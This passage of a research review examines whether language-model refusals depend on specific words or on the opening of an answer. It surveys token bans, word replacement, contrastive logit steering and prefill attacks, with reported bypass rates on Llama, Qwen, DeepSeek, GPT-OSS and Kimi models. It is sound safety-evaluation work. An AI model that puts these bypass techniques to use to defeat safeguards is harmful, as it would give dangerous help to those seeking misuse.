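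Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seldom failed because of a simple arithmetic error. More often, it never reached a final answer or repeated a fragment until it ran out of space. In one case, it kept splitting 216 into longer and longer sums. Doubling the space did not help.

The damage also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the ban hurt base and aligned models about equally. Under the mildest ban, for example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 53% of its correct answers and the aligned version kept 45%. On multiple-choice questions, results fell towards chance because the ban often blocked the answer letter itself. On programming tasks, nearly every model scored zero, because Python has no synonym for "return" and a program without it usually fails to run.

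Refusals are more like trivia answers than programs because English has many ways to say no. If a model stops refusing after a ban on a few tokens, the cause is therefore not a lack of other wording.

### The proposed safety criterion

Kamijo and colleagues suggest using the same kind of intervention to audit refusals. An auditor would ban the main refusal tokens and read what the model writes. The model's alignment is superficial if it immediately produces content that breaks the developer's policy, and its safety is robust if it moves to another safe phrasing or gives a valid reason for declining. They ran no refusal experiment, so their results don't directly show whether any model would still decline safely under such a ban.

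The researchers' method would also need changing. They acknowledge that their rule can miss the first generated token, where most refusals begin. Tokenizers usually mark the start of a word by the space in front of it, but the first word of a chat answer normally follows a line break. A model could therefore write "I" freely and meet its first ban at the second word. If the ban blocked "cannot" and the model wrote "can" instead, it could still complete "I can't", because the apostrophe and "t" continue a word.

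The toy example shows a more basic weakness in the criterion, which is that the verdict depends on where the auditor stops banning tokens. The criterion also covers only two results, a safe alternative and a harmful answer, but a real model may produce neither.

### What each outcome can mean

*A reworded refusal* is the best sign for the model because it shows that declining did not depend on the banned phrase. But the replacement may be another stock phrase that the list missed, like "As" in the toy example, or the banned phrase in a different spelling. Extending the list tests for this. A refusal that explains what is wrong with the particular request is also better evidence than another all-purpose sentence. Even then, the experiment shows only that the model could refuse in another way, not what inside the model produced the refusal.

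*Deflection* means that the model neither refuses nor helps. Asked how to steal card details, it might explain how to protect them. This could be a tactful refusal, or the model may have lost track of the question after an awkward first word. The guidelines for human annotators in *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) use "sidestepped" when the model understood the request but answered a different one, and "nonsense" when it misread the request. Annotators have to infer which happened from the text alone, and the line is not always clear.

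A follow-up message can also help show whether an evasive reply is a refusal. *INSEP* (2026), which tests defences against editing refusals out of a model, examined 163 evasive replies from a model protected by one such defence. The researchers then asked the model to continue or repeated the harmful request. None of the 163 second replies was harmful, so evasion worked as a refusal in that model. If a model deflected under a token ban and then complied at the next turn, the deflection would look more like an accidental effect of the banned words than a refusal.

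*Incoherence* usually suggests that the ban has damaged the model's ability to write, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems. But some developers deliberately train models to produce meaningless text when they start on harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, mentions a well-known defence of this kind, Circuit Breakers. In such a model, nonsense after a ban could result from the safety training. If the same ban leaves answers to harmless requests intact, general damage is a less likely explanation.

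*Compliance* suggests that the refusal depended only on particular words, but it can have other causes. The model may have complied some of the time without the ban. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful prompts with no ban, so only an increase over that rate would count as an effect. The ban may also have covered so many tokens that an affirmative word was the most likely one left. In that case the ban works like a prefill, and the result is evidence about the role of token position more than the role of particular words.

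One way to check for this last effect is to look at the first token the model chose. If harmful answers come only after an affirmative token, the ban has worked mainly as an indirect prefill. If they also come after neutral openings such as "The", the missing refusal words are a better explanation. Neutral openings are common. In the data of Epifantsev and colleagues, "The" and "To" began 59% of Llama-3.1-8B's non-refusals.

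### Controls

A ban on refusal words has to be compared with a ban on other words, because any change might come from restricting the model at all. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) did this for measurements inside models, checking each result for refusal words against 16 matched sets of other words. A token ban can use the same design, with several control lists so that the result does not depend on one unlucky choice of words.

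A control ban should inject about as much surprisal as the refusal ban does, not just remove the same number of tokens. In the toy example, banning "Sure" and "Here" removes two tokens, as does banning "I" and "Sorry", but greedy choice still produces "I", so the injected surprisal is zero. Banning two tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also almost never change the output.

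That is difficult at the first token of an answer to a harmful request, because refusal words are the most likely ones there, and banning any unrelated list will inject less surprisal. An experimenter can get closer by banning the model's most likely openings on harmless requests, where the probability is spread over more tokens. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, includes a test in which Llama-3 8B Instruct's most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26. Banning "Here" alone would often inject little surprisal, so the experimenter would have to ban several openings to match the refusal ban.

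The test should also apply the refusal ban to harmless requests. If the model answers these as well as it did without the ban, the ban has not simply made it worse at answering. For Llama-3.1-8B, a ban on "I" as the first token should pass this check easily, since only 1.7% of the model's non-refusals on the hazardous-knowledge questions began with "I". A ban on "I" throughout the answer is more likely to make answers worse, particularly when the request is for a letter or a story. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are also useful, because a model may refuse them by mistake. If the ban removes these refusals and the model then gives good answers, the ban affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

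General damage needs a separate test, on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. Under the mildest ban in the Taboo results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still solved 16% of the mathematics problems it had solved before, while Gemma-3-12B still solved 90%. If both models stopped refusing under bans that severe, Gemma's change would be easier to attribute to the missing words, while Llama's could be part of a wider breakdown. A ban on a few refusal words is much milder than one that removes the most likely token at every word, so it should normally do less damage. But Llama-3.1-8B appears in a large share of this research, and its results need the check most.

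Damage can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model stops refusing but can no longer write usable instructions, its answer does little harm, and a strict judge will count it as a failure to comply.

For models that reason before answering, the experimenter must also say whether the ban covers the reasoning. In Candussio and colleagues' fixed-list condition, it did not. A model might then reach a refusal in its usual words while reasoning, and only have to rephrase it in the answer. It might also leave the answer blank, in which case a program that reads only the answer would get an empty string. Bin Safi tested a small Microsoft model without any token ban and found that 123 of 900 responses had reasoning but no visible answer. Bin Safi counted these as refusals in the main analysis.

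### Scoring the answers

Searching for refusal phrases is useless once those phrases are banned. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical detector, which counts a response as a successful attack if it has at least ten characters, is not an error message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. If an experimenter bans the words in all 30 phrases, the detector will report a 100% success rate whether the model explains why burglary is wrong, recites a soup recipe, or repeats a fragment of arithmetic until it reaches its length limit.

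Searching for harmful words has the opposite fault, because it can rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. In an example from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a keyword-based harm score gave 30 points to a refusal that called the information "harmful and illegal". A dangerous answer that contained none of the listed words would score 0. Such a score can therefore fall when refusals disappear, making the model appear safer.

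So a person or another model has to read the whole answer. Reading the whole answer and searching it for keywords can give widely different results even without a ban. *INSEP* compared a keyword detector with a language model judge on 500 harmful prompts. The two agreed on 88% of replies from a model with one defence and 65% from a model with another, where the keyword detector missed evasive replies that gave no answer.

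A judge that reads the whole answer can still make mistakes, often because the answer is incoherent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) altered a Llama model's internal features so strongly that the model became unstable. Meta's Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, often marked the resulting nonsense as unsafe. A classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark did better because it is instructed to exclude irrelevant and harmless output.

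That classifier is not always reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with human labels on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers. On some of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The humans labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the set left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. But answers written under a ban are likely to include many of these hard cases.

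The choice of judge can change the result more than the experiment does. Bin Safi gave the same 900 answers to eight language models and asked each to sort them into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, one small judge agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time but never used the compliance label. It put most of the compliant answers under evasion, and the large number of plain refusals kept its overall agreement high. Bin Safi recommends reporting the count for each category, because that exposes this kind of failure, along with the share of answers that do not refuse and the share that comply.

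The share of non-refusals measures how often the model stopped declining, and the share of compliant answers measures how often the user got what they asked for. Deflection and gibberish count as non-refusals but not as compliant answers. The boundaries between these categories need a written rule. When Bin Safi decided to count protective advice, like the answer about card details, as evasion instead of refusal, one judge's non-refusal rate rose by 8.9 percentage points.

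Researchers also define compliance differently. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model went along with the request, even if its instructions would not work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) required an answer to be relevant, usable and, for technical requests, specific enough for an expert to assess. A model that agrees to help and then falls into a loop would probably count as compliant by the first standard but not the second. The leaderboard's automated judges agreed with its human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples, but missed a third of the successful attacks in biology. An experimenter who relies on automated judges therefore needs people to check a sample of the answers written under the ban in each category.

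## What happened when refusal words were suppressed

Researchers have been suppressing refusals since 2023, mostly to see whether they could make a model comply. They counted harmful answers and often grouped all other responses together, so it is hard to tell from their papers whether a model that did not comply had reworded its refusal, changed the subject or produced incoherent text. Their methods also differ. Some suppress a list of words, one blocks a token at a single position, and one changes the score of every token in the vocabulary.

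### Instructions not to refuse

The simplest method is to forbid refusals in the prompt, which requires no access to logits. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 a set of rules that excluded the usual ways of refusing, followed by a harmful request. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled every answer by hand.

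With the rules, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests, up from 3% without them, and Claude to 16%, up from 0%. The set was small, so these were increases from one request to eight for GPT-4 and from none to five for Claude. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and refusals, neither model gave any harmful answers. The content of the rules therefore made the difference, not just the presence of extra instructions.

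The rules also discouraged warnings and negative remarks about the subject, so a model that followed them had to leave out disapproval as well as stock refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues explain the result in two steps. Training to follow instructions makes the model lower the probability of typical refusal openings. Once an answer has started, the model tends to continue it, so the position of words in the answer matters as well as the words themselves.

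GPT-4 still refused 72% of the requests, and Claude refused 84%. Only refusals that followed the rules would count as rewording, and the labels do not separate these from any that ignored the rules. Deflection seems to have been rare, since only one of GPT-4's 32 answers and none of Claude's were labelled confused or off-topic.

The same study also tested an instruction to begin with a particular agreeable sentence. GPT-4 then complied with 22% of the requests, about as many as before, but Claude complied with none. For Claude, at least, ruling out refusal phrases worked better than asking for an agreeable opening. Later researchers changed the logits directly, so their results did not depend on whether the model followed an instruction.

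### Penalties and replacements on early open models

One method from 2023 lowers the logits of listed refusal keywords throughout the answer. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, attribute it to Huang and colleagues. Rachidy and colleagues tested their own defence against a keyword penalty combined with a supplied opening, so we cannot tell from their results which of the two mattered.

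In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) did test the two parts separately, using forced decoding on four open models of six or seven billion parameters with 520 harmful requests. In one condition, the software supplied an agreeable opening and then let the model continue unaided. In another, it supplied no opening but substituted a favourable word whenever the model was about to write one of a few negative words.

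A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and a program checked whether it contained any of the listed refusal phrases.

| Model | Words replaced: judged harmful | Words replaced: no refusal phrase | Opening supplied: judged harmful | Opening supplied: no refusal phrase | Both: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 68% | 83% | 81% | 41% | 91% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50% | 64% | 84% | 55% | 87% |
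| Marcoroni-7B | 71% | 93% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| Llama-2-7B variant | 30% | 92% | 64% | 73% | 69% |

In all four models, the judge counted more harmful answers with the supplied opening than with the word replacement. The phrase check gives the opposite order, but it searches for some of the same words that the software had removed.

With words replaced, 92% of the Llama-2 variant's answers contained no listed refusal phrase, but the judge found only 30% harmful. At least 62% were therefore neither stock refusals nor harmful in the judge's view. They could have been reworded refusals, deflections or nonsense; the paper did not classify them. If many were reworded refusals, this model relied on its usual refusal words much less than the phrase check suggests.

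The judge had weaknesses too. It was Marcoroni-7B, one of the four models under test, and it was given the answer without the request. It could easily miss a harmless-looking answer to a harmful question, or flag a refusal that described a crime in order to condemn it.

Zhang and colleagues also give no figures for the untouched models, but one of their side experiments can roughly stand in for the missing Vicuna figure. They repeated the combined method with a push on the chosen tokens that was usually too weak to change the model's choice, and the judge found 2.7% of the answers harmful. If that is close to Vicuna's ordinary rate, replacing words alone had a large effect and supplying an opening had a somewhat larger one.

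Adding the opening to word replacement raised the share of harmful answers by 18 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. With the opening already in use, word replacement raised it by only 3 to 10 points. The two conditions overlap, because many refusals begin with an apology, and replacing that apology with an expression of pleasure also changes the start of the answer. The difference therefore does not establish that early positions matter more than words.

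Replacing a word is also a stronger intervention than banning it, because the software wrote the opposite into the answer instead of letting the model choose another word. In one example, ChatGLM2 began to explain that a financial crime was serious and illegal. After two replacements, the text described the crime as good and legal, and the model went on to offer advice. Every later token depended on a false statement the model had not chosen, much as it would after a prefill in the middle of an answer.

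Another forced-decoding paper, *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), reports that removing negative words is not enough because models phrase refusals in too many ways, and that refusals can return partway through an answer.

### Blocking one position in a reasoning model

In *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries* (May 2025), Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues banned a blank line instead of refusal words. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, writes its reasoning between two markers before it answers, as do the smaller models DeepSeek released that were trained on its output (distillations). When these models refused certain questions, they usually skipped the reasoning and put a blank line directly after the opening marker. The researchers banned the blank line only at that position.

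The 155 prompts were about politically censored topics. Sixty concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, and the other 95, in English and Chinese, covered a wider range of subjects that Chinese models tend to avoid. The study did not test requests for help hurting someone. Developers may train a model to avoid political subjects using different data and much more uniform answers than they use for dangerous requests. The results therefore cannot show that suppressing refusal words would also overcome refusals of harmful requests. Dam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether safety mechanisms persist.

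This study sorts its outcomes better than the earlier studies did. GPT-4o mini classed each response as an answer, a refusal, evasive propaganda, an empty response or irrelevant text, and rated the reasoning separately. In four distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the ban produced more coherent reasoning and more answers. It also produced more empty responses, in which the model reasoned about the question and then stopped without answering. The paper shows the share of responses in each category only in charts, so the exact size of each change is hard to state.

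To prevent empty responses, the researchers also banned the model from ending its text immediately after the reasoning. This helped in most combinations of model and question set, but in some it increased refusals or official talking points. In those cases, the model got past the point where it usually began to refuse and produced relevant reasoning, but still declined or evaded the question.

Dam and colleagues did not ban a different token at the same position, or apply the ban to harmless questions and count the empty responses. Either control would have made the main result easier to interpret. They say performance on standard benchmarks was unaffected but give no scores. It is also unclear whether the blank line was part of the refusal or only prevented the model from reasoning, in which case the reasoning produced the answers.

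In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse intervention on the 70-billion-parameter distillation. They first examined 300 responses, half of them refusals. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. These percentages imply that it skipped reasoning in about 144 of the 150 refusals and 96 of the 150 other responses. The others included short answers to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the Chinese government's position.

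They then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty reasoning block was therefore usually not enough to cause a refusal, so the model must also have been responding to something in the question.

Rager and colleagues nevertheless argue that skipping the reasoning makes refusal more likely, because it changed the gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "Okay" by a factor of about 3.4. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the gaps. If "Sorry" scored below "Okay" in both conditions, as one might expect with harmless questions, a larger gap would mean that refusal had become less likely. The three refusals are better evidence, and they suggest a small effect.

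Other work on the same family of models supports the view that the blank line reflects something that has already happened inside the model. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a study of how to control this behaviour, measured how much more likely a 7-billion-parameter distillation was to skip its reasoning than to start it. This measure closely tracked the strength of one internal direction, and changing that direction also changed the probability that the model would reason. Banning the blank line blocks the token but leaves in place the internal state that made it likely, which may be why some refusals came back later.

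A model can also refuse without the blank line. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six distillations on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and found a few cases in which the model wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused.

Another model that Rager and colleagues examined shows how easily the outcome at this position can flip. Perplexity, a search company, had retrained the 70-billion-parameter distillation to remove its political censorship. The full-precision version answered questions on ten topics that a compressed version, with its weights rounded to eight bits, refused. In the example they print, the compressed model skips its reasoning and the full-precision one does not. Rounding the weights was enough to bring the refusals back, without anyone banning or supplying a token.

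For harmful requests, the closest evidence comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which also studied a distilled reasoning model. The first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it would refuse. When the researchers started the reasoning with different sentences, some that meant almost the same thing consistently led to opposite outcomes. The position and exact wording of the sentence both seem to have mattered, but the sentence was part of the reasoning, not a stock refusal. Banning "I cannot" only in such a model's final answer would therefore happen after the outcome was mostly settled.

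### Shifting the whole distribution

*The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) introduced Contrastive Logit Steering, which doesn't use a list of words. It runs the same model on the same request under neutral, permissive and restrictive instructions. At each step, it subtracts the restrictive logits from the permissive ones and adds a multiple of the difference to the neutral logits.

An example shows how this differs from a ban. Suppose the neutral logits are 6 for "I", 3 for "Unfortunately" and 2 for "Sure", and that "I" and "Unfortunately" usually begin refusals. If an experimenter bans "I", the model chooses "Unfortunately" and probably still declines. Now suppose the difference between the permissive and restrictive logits is −4 for both refusal words and +2 for "Sure". Adding this difference once to the neutral logits gives 2, −1 and 4, so the model chooses "Sure" without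 a list of refusal words.

Unlike a ban, the shift also makes unlisted refusals less likely and compliant words more likely. If a model complies under such a shift, that does not show that its refusal depended on particular words.

Ratnakar and Vats also force the answer to begin with an agreeable word, because they found that the model could otherwise still open with a refusal despite a strong shift. Their method therefore combines a prefill with a change to every later step.

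The researchers describe their experiments as covering seven model families, but the main tests used seven models from three developers: two of Google's Gemma 3 models, three of Meta's Llama 3 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A separate language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers chose it from three candidates because it agreed best with 100 human labels, and they instructed it to ignore an agreeable opening if the rest of the answer was a refusal. This judge is better than the one in the 2023 forced-decoding study. But its "safe" label covers plain refusals, reworded refusals, deflections and harmless nonsense, so the paper does not record which of these the models produced.

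The effect varied widely between models. Gemma-3-12B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 34% without a shift to 98% at the mildest setting. The smaller Llama models passed 90% at moderate settings. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 68.5%, while the Llama models exceeded 96%.

Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 68.8% of the requests before any shift. This figure probably includes the effect of the forced first word, which the paper describes as part of its experiments generally. If so, a single agreeable word may have caused most of this model's unsafe answers. The paper does not report unsafe-answer rates for the shift without the forced word, or for the same models with neither, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

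According to Ratnakar and Vats, Qwen is more resistant because its safety processing starts earlier in the network. But the contrast between Qwen and Llama is weaker on their second set of requests. There, Qwen2.5-7B reached 90% at a weaker setting than the one that gave 68.5% on the first set, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 95%. The gap between Qwen's two results is larger than the gap between the two models on the second set. All six success rates in the second-set comparison are multiples of five, which suggests a small sample, but the paper does not give its size.

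Strong shifts also damaged the text. The judge rated readability separately on a five-point scale, and the score fell from 3.74 to 2.14 at the strongest setting. An answer labelled unsafe at that setting may therefore be hard to use. The smaller Llama models kept scores above 3 at moderate settings, so a breakdown in their writing is a less likely explanation for the unsafe labels.

The shift also works in reverse, and this result is more informative than the attack about which positions in an answer matter. A mild push towards the restrictive instruction reduced unsafe answers from 68.8% to 9.4% in Llama-3.3-70B and from 34% to 6% in Gemma-3-12B. If the first word was still forced, these models were starting with an agreeable word and then declining. An affirmative beginning made compliance more likely, but a small change to the later probabilities was enough to bring back the refusal.

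### Words or positions

The evidence that refusal depends on early positions in the response is stronger than the evidence that it depends on particular words, though neither is firm. In the best direct comparison, on four models from 2023, supplying the opening of the response had a larger effect than replacing negative words throughout. Replacing those words often changed the opening too, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of words alone. Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 point the other way, but they come from only 32 requests, and the instructions restricted the model's attitude as well as its vocabulary.

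The DeepSeek results concern a position in the reasoning format and provide almost no evidence about refusal words. The whole-distribution shift suppresses refusals in any wording and at every step, so no result from it could distinguish between the two explanations. Its large effects show that output probabilities control whether these models refuse, but that would be true of any model, however deeply safety training had changed it, because the logits are the last thing computed before a token is chosen.

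Developers can deliberately train a model to depend on a single token. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin every refusal with a special token, either the same one for all refusals or a different one for each category of request. Raising or lowering that token's probability then raises or lowers the refusal rate without further training. Even then, the token always comes first, so the model could be relying on the token, its position or both.

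Model size is another reason for caution about the older results. All four models in the 2023 comparison had six or seven billion parameters. Kamijo and colleagues found that banning a model's preferred words reduced accuracy on mathematics problems much more in small models than in large ones. Under the mildest ban, the aligned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters kept 6% of its correct answers, while the one with 32 billion kept 93%. A small model may therefore stop refusing because it is bad at finding other words, and a larger model with the same safety training might be able to reword the refusal.

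An experiment could separate the effect of the words from the effect of their position by banning refusal words only in the first few tokens of some answers, only after those tokens in others, and throughout in a third group. If early position is what matters, the first ban should remove about as many refusals as the third. If the words themselves matter, models under the first ban should often begin neutrally and then refuse in their usual phrases once the ban lifts, and only the third ban should prevent this. Rachidy and colleagues argue that training a model to recover and refuse later offers little protection if someone can also suppress the later refusal. A harmful answer under a ban that lasts throughout could therefore mean either that the model depends on how its answer opens or that the ban stopped it from recovering later.

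## What happens when the answer's first words are supplied

Prefilling leaves the model's whole vocabulary available, so the model can still write "I cannot" at any point after the supplied words. When it gives a harmful answer, it is continuing from an opening it would rarely have written itself, and a lack of refusal words cannot be the cause.

### What a supplied opening changes

When someone supplies the first *k* tokens of the answer, written *ŷ* here, the model's first choice comes at position *k* + 1 and depends on those tokens as well as on the request *x*:

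$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_k)$$

Answers that begin by agreeing rarely turn into refusals, so a model given such a beginning tends to assign refusal words a low probability, even if the request is harmful. *INSEP* describes the model as continuing as though it had already agreed.

A model's overall refusal rate can be split up by opening, where *o* stands for each way the answer might begin:

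$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_o P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid x,o)$$

An ordinary safety test measures how the model responds across all possible openings, weighted by their probability, so the model's usual refusal opening dominates the result. A ban removes some openings and shares their probability among the rest. A prefill sets the probability of one opening to 1, so the test measures only how the model continues from that opening.

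Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I cannot" 97% of the time, "The" 2% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time. Suppose also that it ends up refusing in 99.9% of the answers that begin with "I cannot", 70% of those that begin with "The" and 20% of those that begin with "Sure".

| Intervention | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| "I cannot" banned | 53.3% |
| "The" supplied | 70% |
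| "Sure" supplied | 20% |

Supplying "The" replaces the refusal opening with a neutral word and lowers the refusal rate by 28.5 percentage points. Supplying "Sure" instead lowers it by another 50 points, and this further drop comes from the agreement. The two interventions are about equally strong, with an injected surprisal of 5.6 bits for "The" and 6.6 for "Sure", so the neutral word is a fair control. An experiment with only "Sure" would show a fall of 78.5 points but couldn't separate the two effects. Most studies of prefilling use openings that agree to the request, so their results combine both.

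### How much text it takes

In the 2024 prefilling test by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote freely. It answered 42.1% of the requests harmfully when given the first five tokens of its answer, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Supplying five tokens, only a few words, had about three quarters of the effect of supplying forty. This fits the early peak in the KL comparison on the same model, since harmful text beyond the first few tokens had little left to change.

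The curve also levels off well below 100%. Even when the first forty tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, 43% of the continuations did not get the judge's top score for harm, the only score that counted. Some of these may have been late refusals, and others weak or incomplete answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B reached only 68.6% on the same requests without a supplied opening, so a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to score much higher under this judge.

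*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on five newer models, with 5 to 25 supplied tokens. Across all models and lengths, an average of 49.6% of attempts succeeded. The supplied tokens came from stock sentences agreeing to the request. Qi and colleagues instead used the start of an actual harmful answer, so a longer prefill gave the model more of that answer only in their experiment.

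After the researchers retrained the five models to make refusal more robust, the average fell to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. The rates for those three were stable as the opening grew from 5 to 25 tokens. Within this range, the choice of model mattered far more than the length of the opening. But in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which used much longer texts, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell towards 0 to 15% as the supplied text grew to 2,500 tokens.

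### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

Most early studies tried one or two kinds of opening on a handful of models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 23 kinds on 50 models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from six developers and included Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

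The main test used 179 requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The requests were chosen to be unambiguously harmful, so that a compliant answer could not be explained by the model misinterpreting the request as innocent. The test supplied 23 kinds of opening, ranging from plain agreement to more elaborate text, and none imitated a particular model. Each kind had five versions, making 115 attempts per request.

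Two language models judged the answers. One scored how much an answer would help someone do harm, and the other gave a yes or no. The researchers took the lower of the two scores, so an answer counted as harmful only if the first judge gave it at least four out of five and the second also flagged it. They did not show either judge the supplied opening, which could have made a harmless continuation look harmful if it promised dangerous instructions.

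A model that complied on 1% of independent attempts would have about a 69% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>115</sup>) of complying at least once in 115 attempts. At 4% per attempt, the chance would be 99%. Struppek and colleagues therefore also put each request to each model 115 times with no opening supplied, and compared the results with those from supplied openings.

The researchers report two success rates. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts produced a harmful answer. The best-single-strategy rate is the same share, counting only the five versions of the kind of opening that worked best on a given model. For the baseline, they divided the 115 plain attempts into 23 groups of five and used the most successful group, so that the baseline also benefited from choosing the best result afterwards.

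Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without reasoning first. The success rate was lower for the reasoning version, Qwen3-Next Thinking. With all 23 kinds available, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

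These figures mean less for models that often gave harmful answers without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without one, so an any-strategy rate near 100% adds little to the effect of repeating the request. Most of the Llama models and the smaller DeepSeek distillations also had high rates after repeated plain requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most consistently without a prefill, and nearly all of their increase came from the supplied text.

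The any-strategy rate measures the risk from someone trying to misuse a model, who needs only one success in 115 attempts. It is a poor measure of how strongly refusal depends on the opening, because it can approach 100% even if most openings fail on most requests. Averaged over the six models, a general statement of agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, even with five tries at each. Agreement that named the particular request succeeded on 47.1%, and the three most successful kinds of opening averaged between 67% and 74%.

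All of these openings replaced the model's usual first words, but their results differed, so the content of the supplied text must also have mattered a great deal. Badly garbled openings replaced the refusal too, but they seldom worked. Some of those failures may have been nonsense answers, since garbled openings also tended to lower the Qwen3-Next models' scores on mathematics. In terms of the toy example, a general "yes" behaved more like "The" than like "Sure" in these models.

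The study's requests mostly asked for information and needed little reasoning, and more technical ones might give different results. Both judges were programs, and inspecting answers by hand showed that they had made a small number of errors in each direction. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking in compressed form, with the weights rounded to four bits. Rounding had brought back refusals on political topics in a retrained DeepSeek model, so the full versions of these two could behave somewhat differently.

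### Larger and newer models

Larger models did better under Kamijo and colleagues' word bans, probably because they found other wording, which is of little use against a prefill. Struppek and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families and found mostly similar any-strategy rates. They conclude that a developer's training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

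The clearest exception was the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, where the larger ones were easier to overcome than the smaller ones. The researchers suggest this may be because only part of the network in these models processes each token, but they did not test that explanation. The any-strategy rate is also badly suited to detecting an effect of size, because nearly every model scores close to 100%, which would hide a moderate advantage for the larger ones.

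A later test used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters and is one of the largest models whose developer has promised to release the weights. Moonshot AI planned to release them on November 4, 2026, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published on November 9, reports FAR.AI's finding that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

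They used the same short text for every request, so the rise cannot come from trying different openings until one worked. The model's weights were also the same in both conditions. The result therefore shows more clearly than the any-strategy rates that refusal can depend almost entirely on how the answer begins. The figure is given as "up to" 99.4%, so it is the highest of several, and one effective text does not show that other openings would work as well. Still, Kimi-K2-Thinking had already exceeded 90% with the most effective single kind of opening in the February study, and Moonshot's newer and more capable model was no harder to overcome.

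### Prefilling a model that reasons first

With a reasoning model, an experimenter can supply the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. In their main tests, Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of the reasoning. When this produced harmful content from DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking or the Qwen3 models, nearly all of it typically appeared in the reasoning, and the model then often refused in its final answer.

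The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning was usually well organised and anyone running the model can read it. That is sensible for measuring risk, but the responses are mixed evidence about where safety behaviour lies, because the model wrote a long harmful text and still declined when it reached the place where its answer normally starts. Safety training may have tied refusal to that place, which the prefill did not alter.

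GPT-OSS behaved differently. When the researchers supplied the start of its reasoning, the larger version gave harmful answers to only 25% of the requests, even counting every request for which at least one kind of opening worked. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and supplied the start of the final answer, the rate by the same count was at least 99% for both sizes of GPT-OSS. These models seem to decide whether to refuse while reasoning, and without that stage the final answer had almost no protection.

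This is nearly the reverse of what Dam and colleagues found with political questions, where restoring the reasoning in DeepSeek's distilled models led them to answer more often. Whether reasoning is protective therefore depends on where training has taught the model to decline, as Young's argument about the positions where harm is decided would predict.

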